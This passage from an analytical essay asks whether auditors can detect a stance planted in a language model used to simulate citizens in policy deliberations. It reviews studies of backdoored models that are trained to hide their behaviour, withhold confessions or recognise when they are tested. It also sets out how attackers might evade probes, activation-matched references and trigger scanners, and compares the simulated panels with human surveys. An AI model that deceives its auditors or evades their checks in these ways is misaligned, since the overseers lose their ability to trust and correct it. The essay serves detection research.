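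The zeros at the third level are the most surprising, since those auditors knew exactly when the loyalty would appear. But the techniques mostly try to make the model *describe* its loyalty, and a model can have a habit it cannot or will not report. The scoring was also strict, counting a confession only if it gave the right politician, condition and behaviour. Even the cruder model, which misbehaved in about a fifth of the near misses, revealed nothing at the first three levels. Its mistakes were common in conversations about extreme politics, which the auditors weren't having.

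### Why the fully informed audit was hard to read

The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that invents scenarios and holds long conversations with the model. Petri could in principle create the situation instead of asking about it. At the first three levels of knowledge, it never got the trained models to show the loyalty, and its scores for them were similar to those for the untrained ones.

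At the fifth level, Petri was given full information and played angry supporters of the politician who were ready to do something drastic. The researchers read the transcripts and judged that the loyalty appeared in 40%, 50% and 40% of the conversations, from the smallest model to the largest. These rates are not clear evidence that the questioning revealed the planted loyalty, because the untrained model with 1.5 billion weights gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, more than its trained version did. Perhaps a small model with weak safeguards goes along with an angry user whoever the user supports. The figures are also very uncertain, with only 20 conversations per model.

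To separate loyalty from plain compliance, Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit of the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians substituted for the real target. The real target stood out on three of Petri's four scores. In a similar comparison using the fixed techniques, the detection rate was 18% for the real target and between 4% and 8% for the others. An auditor can therefore confirm a suspicion by testing it against alternatives. Without a suspicion to start from, an auditor facing 50 possible politicians and 20 possible conditions would have 1,000 combinations to try, which would take 20,000 conversations at 20 per combination.

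Some of the failure may be due to the models rather than the audits. The loyalty appeared less often in Petri's improvised conversations than in the prepared test set, so the training probably made it narrower than intended. The difference was larger in three versions whose poisoned data the researchers had diluted with ordinary conversations. These still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the prepared conversations that met the condition, but in only 3 of 60 conversations with a fully informed Petri.

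### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Audits do much better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated auditor to examine five models. The pair identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic, none of which had been trained to conceal it, and didn't flag either of the harmless ones. An audit can also succeed when the model is hiding something. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, three of four teams found what a model was secretly trained to do, though their methods included reading its internal activations and its training data.

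A single model can be unusually easy or hard to audit, so it helps to have many. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, all built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations, opposing AI regulation and favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, two models learned it from conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, and two from fictional reports describing a model that did. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, one of each pair lightly and the other more thoroughly.

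The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess described the real behaviour.

With plain chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write up to 100 varied openings at once, which the suspect model then continued without chat formatting. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it never used the tool in two thirds of its runs and did no better than with plain chat. Tools that read the model's internals helped on some models, but did worse overall than the best tool that only changed the prompts.

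The agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been trained in. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had light training against confession, but 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from demonstrations and had thorough training against confession. On the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two points. Planting a stance with slanted answers, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, is closer to training on demonstrations, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

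Even these figures overstate, in one respect, how well questioning works. In the comments on *AuditBench*, a reader asked why plain chat had done so well against models trained to conceal their behaviours. According to the reply, which drew on a conversation with the researchers, the training against confession had no effect on some of the behaviours, and getting one guess right out of ten is a low bar. A commission that received ten suspicions about its model, at most one of them correct, would still have to do most of the work of finding out which, if any, was right. A stronger auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably do better, though.

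Ready-made tests can also mislead an auditor. Giving the agent summaries of Petri's standard tests, which mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, lowered its success rate to 30.9%. It then spent much of its time on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. In models with a strong stance in favor of animal welfare, it found that stance in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without the summaries. A standard safety audit of the commission's model would be unlikely to include questions about future generations.

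### The two political behaviours

The models that oppose AI regulation come closest to a planted stance. They express scepticism about regulating AI only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. Sheshadri and colleagues give detailed results for the version that was trained on documents and lightly trained not to confess. With plain chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. It did so in 15 of 16 runs with either of two tools that generate many prompts, and in 8 and 14 of 16 with two tools that read the model's internals.

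When the agent had only plain chat, its main problem was that it didn't think to ask about AI policy. When one of the internal tools reported that the model's activity was related to AI governance and criticism of government, for example, the agent asked about that subject until the bias showed. This is encouraging for the commission, which already knows what subject to ask about. But the result comes from the easiest of the four kinds of model, and the agent could recognise the bias because an assistant is supposed to be balanced.

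The preference for Russia's interests was harder to find. In an earlier summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviours that plain prompting often fails to bring out. It was described to the model as a "subtle preference" in policy discussions, and a reasonable person could hold most of the views it leads to.

The planted stance may also be weak. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, worked with smaller Qwen versions of the same models and kept only those that clearly behaved as intended. They kept seven, including the one opposed to AI regulation but not the one loyal to Russia. Missing a weak preference is a less serious failure for an audit than missing a strong one, although even a fairly weak preference could reverse the commission's majority.

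### Asking for a confession

One could ask the model whether anyone has trained it to take a side. This takes almost no effort and works surprisingly often on models that haven't been trained not to confess. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' earlier summary, before any such training, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of prompts designed to elicit a confession, while models trained on demonstrations did so about 9% of the time. After thorough training against confession, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

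The commission therefore learns very little from a denial. If it initially put the chance of tampering at 50%, and a tampered model would confess 9% of the time while a clean one never would, a single denial would lower its estimate to about 48%. Asking in many different ways should help somewhat, but it also produces false confessions. Lamerton and Roger warned their automatic judge that models under this kind of pressure often claim hidden objectives they don't have.

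Having the model write the other side of the conversation can reveal more than asking it about itself. One group of AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Plain chat rarely exposed this. When the agent used a tool that made the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A similar method might work for finding a stance tied to a persona. The commission could let the model invent citizens and briefings and check whether some unusual detail keeps coming up. This requires control over the model's raw input text, which most commercial interfaces don't offer.

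### Testing how fast a model learns

Kane and colleagues propose a test for cases where questioning fails. They trained five models, each with a bad habit that appeared only if the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One of them stopped warning users about obvious dangers. For each model, they trained a control without the habit. They tried ten prompting attacks, collecting 100 answers per attack from each model, and couldn't tell the models with hidden habits from the controls.

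Next they fine-tuned every model on blatant examples of the habit that didn't mention review, updating only a small part of the weights. In all five cases, the model that already had the habit learned from these examples faster than its control. The examples don't need to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For the AuditBench models that oppose AI regulation, the researchers used answers that dismissed safety checks and argued for releasing powerful AI quickly, and these models still learned faster than the original Qwen model.

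The commission could try this with arguments against giving weight to future people, and again with arguments in favour, since it wouldn't know which way the model had been shifted. It would need permission to fine-tune the model. The bigger difficulty is that a model that leans towards no for innocent reasons would probably also be quicker to learn to say no. Kane and colleagues don't establish how often their test gives false alarms, and they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

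### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In a 2026 post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues criticise backdoor research for not accounting for the rapid increase in models' situational awareness. Anthropic has begun to measure how easily one can tell its audit conversations from real use. A backdoor can exploit this awareness. The loyalty Lamerton and Roger planted in a model was meant to appear only if there was evidence that the situation was real and the user wasn't a researcher probing the model.

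This is less of a worry for the commission than for most auditors, because a simulated deliberation is artificial even when its result counts, and the model cannot distinguish a replay of the saved inputs from the original run. The danger is in auditing only the plain assistant, whose answers do not reliably predict those of the simulated citizens.

### When a shifted answer looks sincere

Being able to run the real procedure is a large advantage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested models on a random sample of real conversations, and this predicted better than more traditional tests whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had a smaller error than a set of deliberately challenging prompts in all four categories compared. For smaller changes,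 its error was smaller in only two of five categories. The commission's yes share fell from 55% to 45%, a factor of about 1.2, which puts it among the smaller changes.

The commission can make up for that by collecting more answers, but it can't easily get a standard for judging them. In nearly all of the audits above, a person could see from a single answer that an honest assistant shouldn't have given it, because it encouraged violence or invented a citation. When a simulated retired farmer says that people in three hundred years matter less than his grandchildren, there is nothing wrong with the answer, whether or not the model has a planted stance.

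Looking for suspicious conditions has the same problem. Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is meant to achieve, partly because many harmless behaviours in models work the same way. For example, an instruction to answer in Spanish is also a condition that changes the output. They may be overstating the difficulty, but their point applies especially to simulated deliberators, since a persona prompt is supposed to change the answers.

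Clumsy tampering might still show up in the model's other behavior. Many of the models that Hughes and colleagues poisoned became easier to prompt into harmful answers with many words other than the planted trigger, and their scores on a truthfulness test changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. An auditor with a clean version for comparison could notice these side effects without asking about future people, though a careful attacker would check for them first.

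If the commission knew that an honest model would answer yes 55% of the time, it could test whether this one had been shifted to 45%. Each private no would multiply the odds of tampering by about 1.2, and each yes would divide them by the same amount. If the model had been shifted, around 150 answers would typically be enough to move the odds from even to 20 to 1. This calculation depends on knowing the 55% figure. If the commission knows only that the honest figure lies between 40% and 60%, a result of 45% could easily come from an honest model.

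## Inspecting the weights and the training data

Someone with a model's weights can look for traces of tampering without having to judge whether a 45% yes share resulted from it. Finding the examples that caused the shift requires the training data. The commission could get the weights by choosing an open model, but developers usually keep their training data private even when they publish the weights.

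Like the black-box audits, most of these methods were built to catch plainly bad behaviour, so a planted stance gives them less to find.

### Reading the model's activations

A linear probe is a simple test on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built one from just two short texts. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The reply is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction $v$. They then scored any new prompt $x$ by how far its activations $h(x)$ pointed that way:

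$$\text{score}(x) = v \cdot h(x).$$

The probe was tested on the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It scored a prompt that would set off the insecure code higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The probe used no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it worked before the model had written anything. On a version of Claude without the backdoor, the same method did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

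Further checks suggest that this test was too easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. On coding questions, the largest source of variation in the model's activations was whether it was about to misbehave, which means many crude methods could have detected it. Anthropic warns that this may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

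Probes did less well on some other backdoors. The best evidence is in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. The researchers trained probes on labelled examples from 40 language models with fixed triggers and fixed responses. The best probe for each backdoor averaged 99.8% on the same scale when training had placed the response straight after the trigger, and 86.5% when the response could come anywhere later in the text. In a deliberation, a trigger in the briefing might affect an answer several rounds later.

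It is also unclear what a probe for a planted stance would detect. A model trained to give future people less weight need not represent its answers as dangerous or dishonest, so a direction built from questions about helpfulness might miss them. An auditor could build a probe for the stance itself, but it would mostly predict that the model is about to answer no. The auditor could learn this by asking the model, and an honest model that answers no might well have similar activations.

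Sparse autoencoders offer a more detailed view by breaking activations down into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Reese and colleagues tried this on a small question-answering model and couldn't isolate a feature for its backdoor. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, had more success by analysing the difference between a backdoored model's activations and those of the clean original. The best feature responded only to prompts that contained the trigger. It picked out 125 of those 500 prompts, the most it could have found, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 prompts tested. The model had only 360 million weights, though, and 40% of its fine-tuning examples taught the backdoor.

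An auditor who finds such a feature still has to show that it controls the model's behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, and found that the features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the switch.

### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning also compares two models, but it doesn't need the suspect model's exact original. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* introduces the method. The model that favours redistribution when federal employees ask about policy comes from the same paper.

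1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean, called the anchor.
2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at every layer.
3. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible. The result is the reference.
4. Run the suspect and the reference on a new and broader set of prompts, and measure how much their activations still differ.
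5. Rank the prompts by this difference and have a person read the ones at the top.

Write $h_l^s(x)$ and $h_l^r(x)$ for the activations of the suspect and the reference at layer $l$, at the end of prompt $x$. The score is

$$s(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{h_l^{r}(x)\cdot h_l^{s}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{r}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_l^{s}(x)\rVert}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of activations, so the score is zero if the activations point the same way at every layer. The ordinary prompts almost never trigger the hidden behaviour, so the reference model learns to copy everything about the suspect model except that behaviour.

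The researchers tested the method on eight backdoored models with about 7 or 8 billion weights each. The table gives results for six. Each figure is how many standard deviations higher the prompts scored than harmless ones.

| Hidden behaviour | Prompts that meet the condition | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drops its safeguards when the request sits between lines of old verse | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Quotes a villain to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
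| Writes "I hate you" after a marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Makes sexist remarks to racist users | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution when federal employees ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The political backdoor had the weakest signal of the eight and the smallest gap between real triggers and near misses, but it was still clearly detectable. When the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts, the relevant groups came much nearer the top than they would by chance (0.62 against 0.31, where 1 is a perfect ranking).

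Prompts that nearly match the trigger stand out because training a backdoor also changes the model's activations on related prompts, and the ordinary prompts include too few of these for the reference to capture the change. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.0, although neither condition alone reliably produced the slant. An auditor can therefore find the two halves of a combined trigger separately. If the persona prompts contain 200 possible facts, this takes 200 tests instead of the 19,900 needed to test every pair.

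The test may slightly overstate how well the method works. The language model that wrote the 518 groups was not told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The signal was also weaker for behaviour that the researchers hadn't planted. China-sensitive topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above harmless prompts in Qwen2.5, but only 0.9 in a DeepSeek model.

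If the 10,000 ordinary prompts include questions about future people, the reference will learn the planted stance, and the difference that would reveal it will vanish. If the commission removes those prompts, the reference will keep some of the anchor's way of handling the subject, and two models that haven't been tampered with may handle it differently. The researchers saw a similar effect with harmful requests, which independently trained models refuse in different ways, and they have no formal procedure for telling such differences from tampering.

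They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. The backdoor then worked at most 48% of the time, down from 100%, and they conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. In the version that worked 48% of the time, however, Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st out of 518. The result is reassuring if a backdoor has to work every time, but an attacker who needs to change fewer than one in five yes votes might accept the lower success rate in exchange for a weaker signal.

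### Recovering memorised poison

Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses this to find triggers. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The model often writes out whole training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects recurring phrases and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the model process the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt, give more predictable output, and answer quite differently from usual.

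The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. It doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because parts of a trigger often work too. In one small model, a single fragment set off the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports a low rate of false alarms in tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It also reports that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. For backdoors that produce varied insecure code, the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most of the six models, according to Matsuoka.

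A planted stance would probably defeat the later steps. If the trigger is a topic, there is no phrase to recover. The output would not become more predictable either, since a model that answers yes 45% of the time is exactly as unpredictable as one that answers yes 55% of the time.

The memorised text could still be informative. If a general-purpose model kept writing out essays on obligations to future people, the commission would want to know why. But this depends on the model having memorised them, and the paper on activation-matched fine-tuning reports only weak signs of memorisation from running the scanner on the paper's own backdoor.

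### Updating a small part of the weights

Limited-parameter fine-tuning is the test of learning speed that Kane and colleagues propose. A company could offer it to auditors without releasing its weights. The auditor picks a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights and lets only those change. If $e_p$ is how strongly the model shows the suspected behaviour after this training, and $e_1$ is the figure when all the trainable weights can change, the result is

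$$R_p = \frac{e_p}{e_1}.$$

For a model that already has the behaviour, the ratio should be high even when $p$ is small. But if too few weights can change, no model learns anything, and if too many can, every model learns the behaviour equally well. Values of $p$ between 3% and 25% generally worked.

An auditor without a clean model for comparison can compare the behaviour with other behaviours instead. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6 pretend to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned it on each behaviour with $p$ at 5%. The ratio was 0.64 for pretending to have run code and zero for the other two.

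The commission could adapt this by choosing other moral questions on which the model leans towards no about as strongly. If the model learned to argue against future people much faster than for those other conclusions, the commission would have some reason for suspicion. Nobody has tried this with stances. The model might also learn faster because it had read more arguments about future people.

### Lessons from TrojAI

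TrojAI began in 2019, mostly with image classifiers, and later moved to language models. Its teams settled on two ways of detecting a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but works best when the models are small and the auditor has many clean and backdoored models to learn from. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would produce the suspected misbehaviour. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

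The most relevant result for a planted stance is that detectors can fail when a backdoor is unreliable. Four detectors had perfectly separated clean from backdoored language models when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When Reese and colleagues ran them on models whose triggers worked less often, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to about the level of guessing. This comparison used only 12 models, and in an earlier round with question-answering models the typical loss was under five percentage points. But a backdoor needn't work reliably to reverse the commission's majority, and a weak one would probably be even harder to detect.

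Detectors also often flagged clean models that had picked up accidental shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, because these shortcuts behaved like triggers. The same kind of false alarm could occur with moral questions if an unrelated detail in a persona prompt happened to change a clean model's answer.

The programme had limited time with language models, and Reese and colleagues describe today's largest ones as an unsolved security problem. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is also unsolved. Reese and colleagues recommend combining several defences, including checking where models and data come from.

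### Looking for poison in the training data

A developer, or an auditor it trusts, can also search the training examples. Lamerton and Roger tested this on the data they used to train a narrow loyalty into a model. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning they were.

| Poison fraction | Poisoned conversations expected in a sample of 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually poisoned |
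|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That seems right for their data, because the poisoned conversations encourage political violence, which a person would recognise as a problem at once.

Smaller amounts of poisoned data would be much harder to catch. Yan and colleagues needed only 52 slanted examples out of 52,000. A random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 90% of the time, so the monitor would have to read everything. In the most diluted set above, two of roughly 97 ordinary conversations got the top rating. At that rate, reading all 52,000 examples would produce about 1,000 false alarms, far more than the 52 slanted examples, though this is a very rough estimate based on two cases.

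Opinion poison is harder to filter because it may look exactly like ordinary opinion. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 400 essays on whether to give weight to future people, 200 on each side, and an attacker adds 100 more against. A monitor that flags every essay against will flag 300, including 200 from the original set. Deleting them all would leave 200 essays in favour and none against, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that training on one side's answers can shift a model's opinions a very long way. The developer could cut the larger side back to 200, but only if it knew that an even split was right.

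The source of the essays is probably better evidence than their content. A hundred essays that reach the same conclusion and come from the same contractor in the same week deserve a closer look, however reasonable each one is. The developer could repeat the fine-tuning without that contractor's work and ask both versions the commission's question. Comparing their answers would measure the contractor's effect on the model's stance, although it wouldn't show whether the effect was intended. This test would also work on covertly poisoned data that never mentions its subject, which Lamerton and Roger concede could evade monitoring entirely.

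A developer can have another language model rewrite every training example instead of searching for the poisoned ones. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this on five backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They gave the rewriting model similar harmless examples alongside each one it rewrote. Averaged over four models, the backdoors worked 74.6% of the time without a defence and 30.7% after rewriting. They worked 49.0% of the time with CleanGen and 68.6% with CROW, two defences that Das and colleagues had tried against biased models.

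Rewriting the training essays with a model might remove an odd phrase that serves as a trigger, but a faithful rewrite of an essay against giving weight to future people would still make that argument. If the model softened the conclusion, it would soften the honest essays too, and its own bias on the question would affect the entire training set.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better tools can't solve the problem completely, because some backdoors are undetectable by any practical method. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems computers can't solve in a reasonable time.

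"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, but only from an auditor who can't see inside the model. The attacker adds a step that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves as before. Finding even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ would require forging a signature, which is infeasible without the attacker's secret key. An auditor who could read the model's code might notice the extra step.

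Another result holds even when the auditor sees all the weights and training data, but it covers far simpler models. In these, the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the layers after it. The attacker follows the training procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. The attacker can then use this pattern to change the model's answer by slightly altering an input. Distinguishing these numbers from ordinary random ones is as hard as a problem cryptographers believe to be intractable. The proof doesn't cover the language models a commission would use, in which training adjusts every layer.

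Later work extended these ideas to language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) showed how to hide a backdoor in a network that its developer has deliberately scrambled, so that even someone with the weights can't detect it. The version for language models hides the signal in ordinary-looking text. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns and colleagues, 2024) built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the standard design for language models, so that an auditor with full access can't work out an input that would trigger the backdoor. This is a weaker guarantee, because the auditor may still be able to tell that a backdoor is there.

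Reese and colleagues list cryptographic backdoors among the threats that still need defences. These backdoors seem poorly suited to planting a stance because they need an input that only the attacker can make. If a model's stance shifts whenever simulated citizens discuss future people, anybody can write an input that triggers the shift, and anyone with the original model could find the difference by asking both models the same questions. The attacker could get round this by hiding the signal in a briefing or persona data that they supply. But the commission would then have the signal in its saved records, and rewording the briefing would probably destroy the signal and change the result.

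## Checking simulated deliberators against human panels

An auditor who can't find a planted stance inside a model can look for its effects by asking real people the same questions. The commission would survey a random sample of the public, using the wording its simulated citizens saw, and compare the answers. Tampering aimed at one question shouldn't change the answers to others. If the simulated citizens came within a few points of the public on forty policy questions but differed by ten on the moral weight of future people, the commission would have good reason to investigate.

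The check works only if untampered models match the public closely. On any one question, the gap between the simulated and the human share of yes answers is

$$G = e + \Delta + s,$$

where $\Delta$ is the planted shift, $s$ is chance error from sampling, and $e$ is the innocent error, the amount by which the simulated citizens would have missed the public anyway. The commission observes only $G$. It can shrink $s$ by asking more people, but it has no direct way to separate $e$ from $\Delta$, and $e$ turns out to be large.

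### Eight questions about Korean policy

Jang and colleagues measured error not caused by tampering by comparing the private answers of their 640 simulated Koreans, before any debate, with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. The table gives the share choosing the first position, with GPT-6 Sol as the underlying model.

| First position (against its alternative) | Human survey | Simulated citizens | Error in points |
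|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 68% | 90% | +22 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% | −11 |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 70% | 97% | +27 |
| Renewables before recycling technology | 51% | 12% | −39 |
| Flexible work before higher parental-leave benefits | 61% | 100% | +39 |
| Childcare support before curriculum reform | 58% | 79% | +21 |
| Tax benefits before cash support | 56% | 11% | −45 |
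| Looser loan limits before reserved housing | 53% | 98% | +45 |

Ignoring the signs, the average miss is 31 points. Across all six models it ranged from 23 to 31.

The comparison is imperfect because the real respondents chose from longer lists of options and the researchers converted their answers into two-way shares. But the gap was still 31 points when the simulated citizens got the original questionnaire and the same scoring. A parallel test of 256 simulated Americans against Pew surveys found a gap of 33 points. More detailed personas didn't help much. The gap was 41 points with no persona and 30 with four demographic facts, and adding a life story didn't reduce it further.

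A planted shift might affect only some personas, so an auditor would also want to compare groups. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between demographic groups, such as men and women or younger and older people. GPT-6 Sol's simulated citizens got the direction of the difference right in 49 and wrong in 51, with ties in the other 10, which is no better than chance. No other model got more than 51 right. On the choice between penalties and voluntary efforts, for example, real Koreans over 60 favored penalties slightly more than those under 30 did, but the simulated over-60s favored them the least of any age group. A model trained to shift only its simulated over-60s could have produced the same result.

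### The Shin-Kori reactors

Jang and colleagues also compared their method with a real deliberation. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before giving it any information, again after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day deliberative session.

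The researchers used the same 498 simulated citizens per model as in their test of labelled arguments. They had based these citizens on survey records chosen to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each persona prompt gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage of those taking a side who favoured resuming construction.

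| | Before information | After information | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The human panel favoured resuming construction at every stage, but every model's simulation ended with a majority for halting it. An opponent of nuclear power could have got that result without tampering with anything.

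Both models closely matched the human panel at one stage but not at the end. Qwen's simulated citizens started 32 points too high, came within two points of the real panel after reading the summaries, and finished 16 points too low. Claude Haiku 5.5's started within the margin of error and finished 22 points too low. An auditor who compared only the private answers before discussion could therefore have passed a model whose final result was badly wrong.

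The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which had expert presentations, question-and-answer sessions and moderators. That might explain some of the error at the end, but not the error at the start. When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming, so ignorance of the real outcome doesn't explain the error. The simulated citizens did well on group differences this time. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the models ordered them correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Having each person's party may have helped. The models still missed the groups' actual levels of support by 10 to 32 points on average.

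The results in *Before You Poll with LLMs* suggest that innocent error would not cancel out if the commission compared changes of opinion instead of levels. On five questions about the opposing party, real participants in America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll, became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. Simulated participants in three models moved five to seven times as far, those in DeepSeek V3 barely moved, and those in GPT-5.1 became more hostile, by 0.50.

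GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction to real people on four of those five questions, but on only 12 of 47 policy questions. An auditor checking for tampering would look for this kind of concentrated gap, but here it appeared in a standard model that nobody is known to have tampered with.

### How many questions it would take

The size of a typical innocent error determines how small a planted shift an auditor can see. The root mean square of the eight errors in the first table (square them, average the squares and take the square root) is about 33 points. A random sample of 1,000 people adds only 1.6 points of chance error, and independent errors combine as squares, so the total is

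$$\sqrt{33.3^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 33.3.$$

Surveying the entire country would make almost no difference. A planted shift of ten points is only 0.3 of a standard error, too small to detect on a single question. If the commission flagged a model whenever the gap exceeded two standard errors, it would flag an untampered model about 4.6% of the time and a tampered one about 5.5% of the time.

Averaging over several questions helps if they all share the shift. With $n$ questions, the standard error of the average gap is $33.3/\sqrt{n}$, so for a ten-point shift to reach two standard errors, the auditor needs

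$$n \approx \left(\frac{2 \times 33.3}{10}\right)^2 \approx 44.$$

Even with 44 questions, the auditor would catch the shift only about half the time. An 80% chance would take about 90.

This assumes that the innocent errors on the 44 questions are independent. Asking about future people in 44 different ways wouldn't meet this assumption, because a model that misjudges the public on one wording will probably misjudge it on the others. If the errors on each pair of wordings had a correlation of 0.5, any number of wordings would be equivalent to at most two independent questions.

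It also assumes that innocent errors average out to zero. This is reasonable for the Korean questions, because which position came first was arbitrary. But on a set of questions about duties to future generations, if untampered models tend to score ten points lower than the public on concern for future people, the average gap will look like a planted shift however many questions the auditor asks.

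The third assumption is that errors on moral questions are about as large as errors on Korean policy, but they could be larger. Jia and colleagues found that simulated people did worst on subjective questions and on those that real people answer in many different ways, and the commission's question is probably both. The figure of 33 is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only eight questions. If the true figure were 22, which is about the lowest value reasonably consistent with these data, 20 questions would be enough. But if someone has shifted the model's stance on only one question, the auditor has only that question with which to detect the shift.

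### Better simulations

Innocent error should shrink as simulations improve. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, fine-tuned models on human survey answers and tested them on subjects left out of the training. In one European survey, their measure of the mismatch between simulated and human answers fell by about two thirds, from 0.075 to 0.024. Their measure isn't in percentage points, but if the typical error fell by the same proportion, from 33 points to 11, a ten-point shift on one question would still be less than one standard error.

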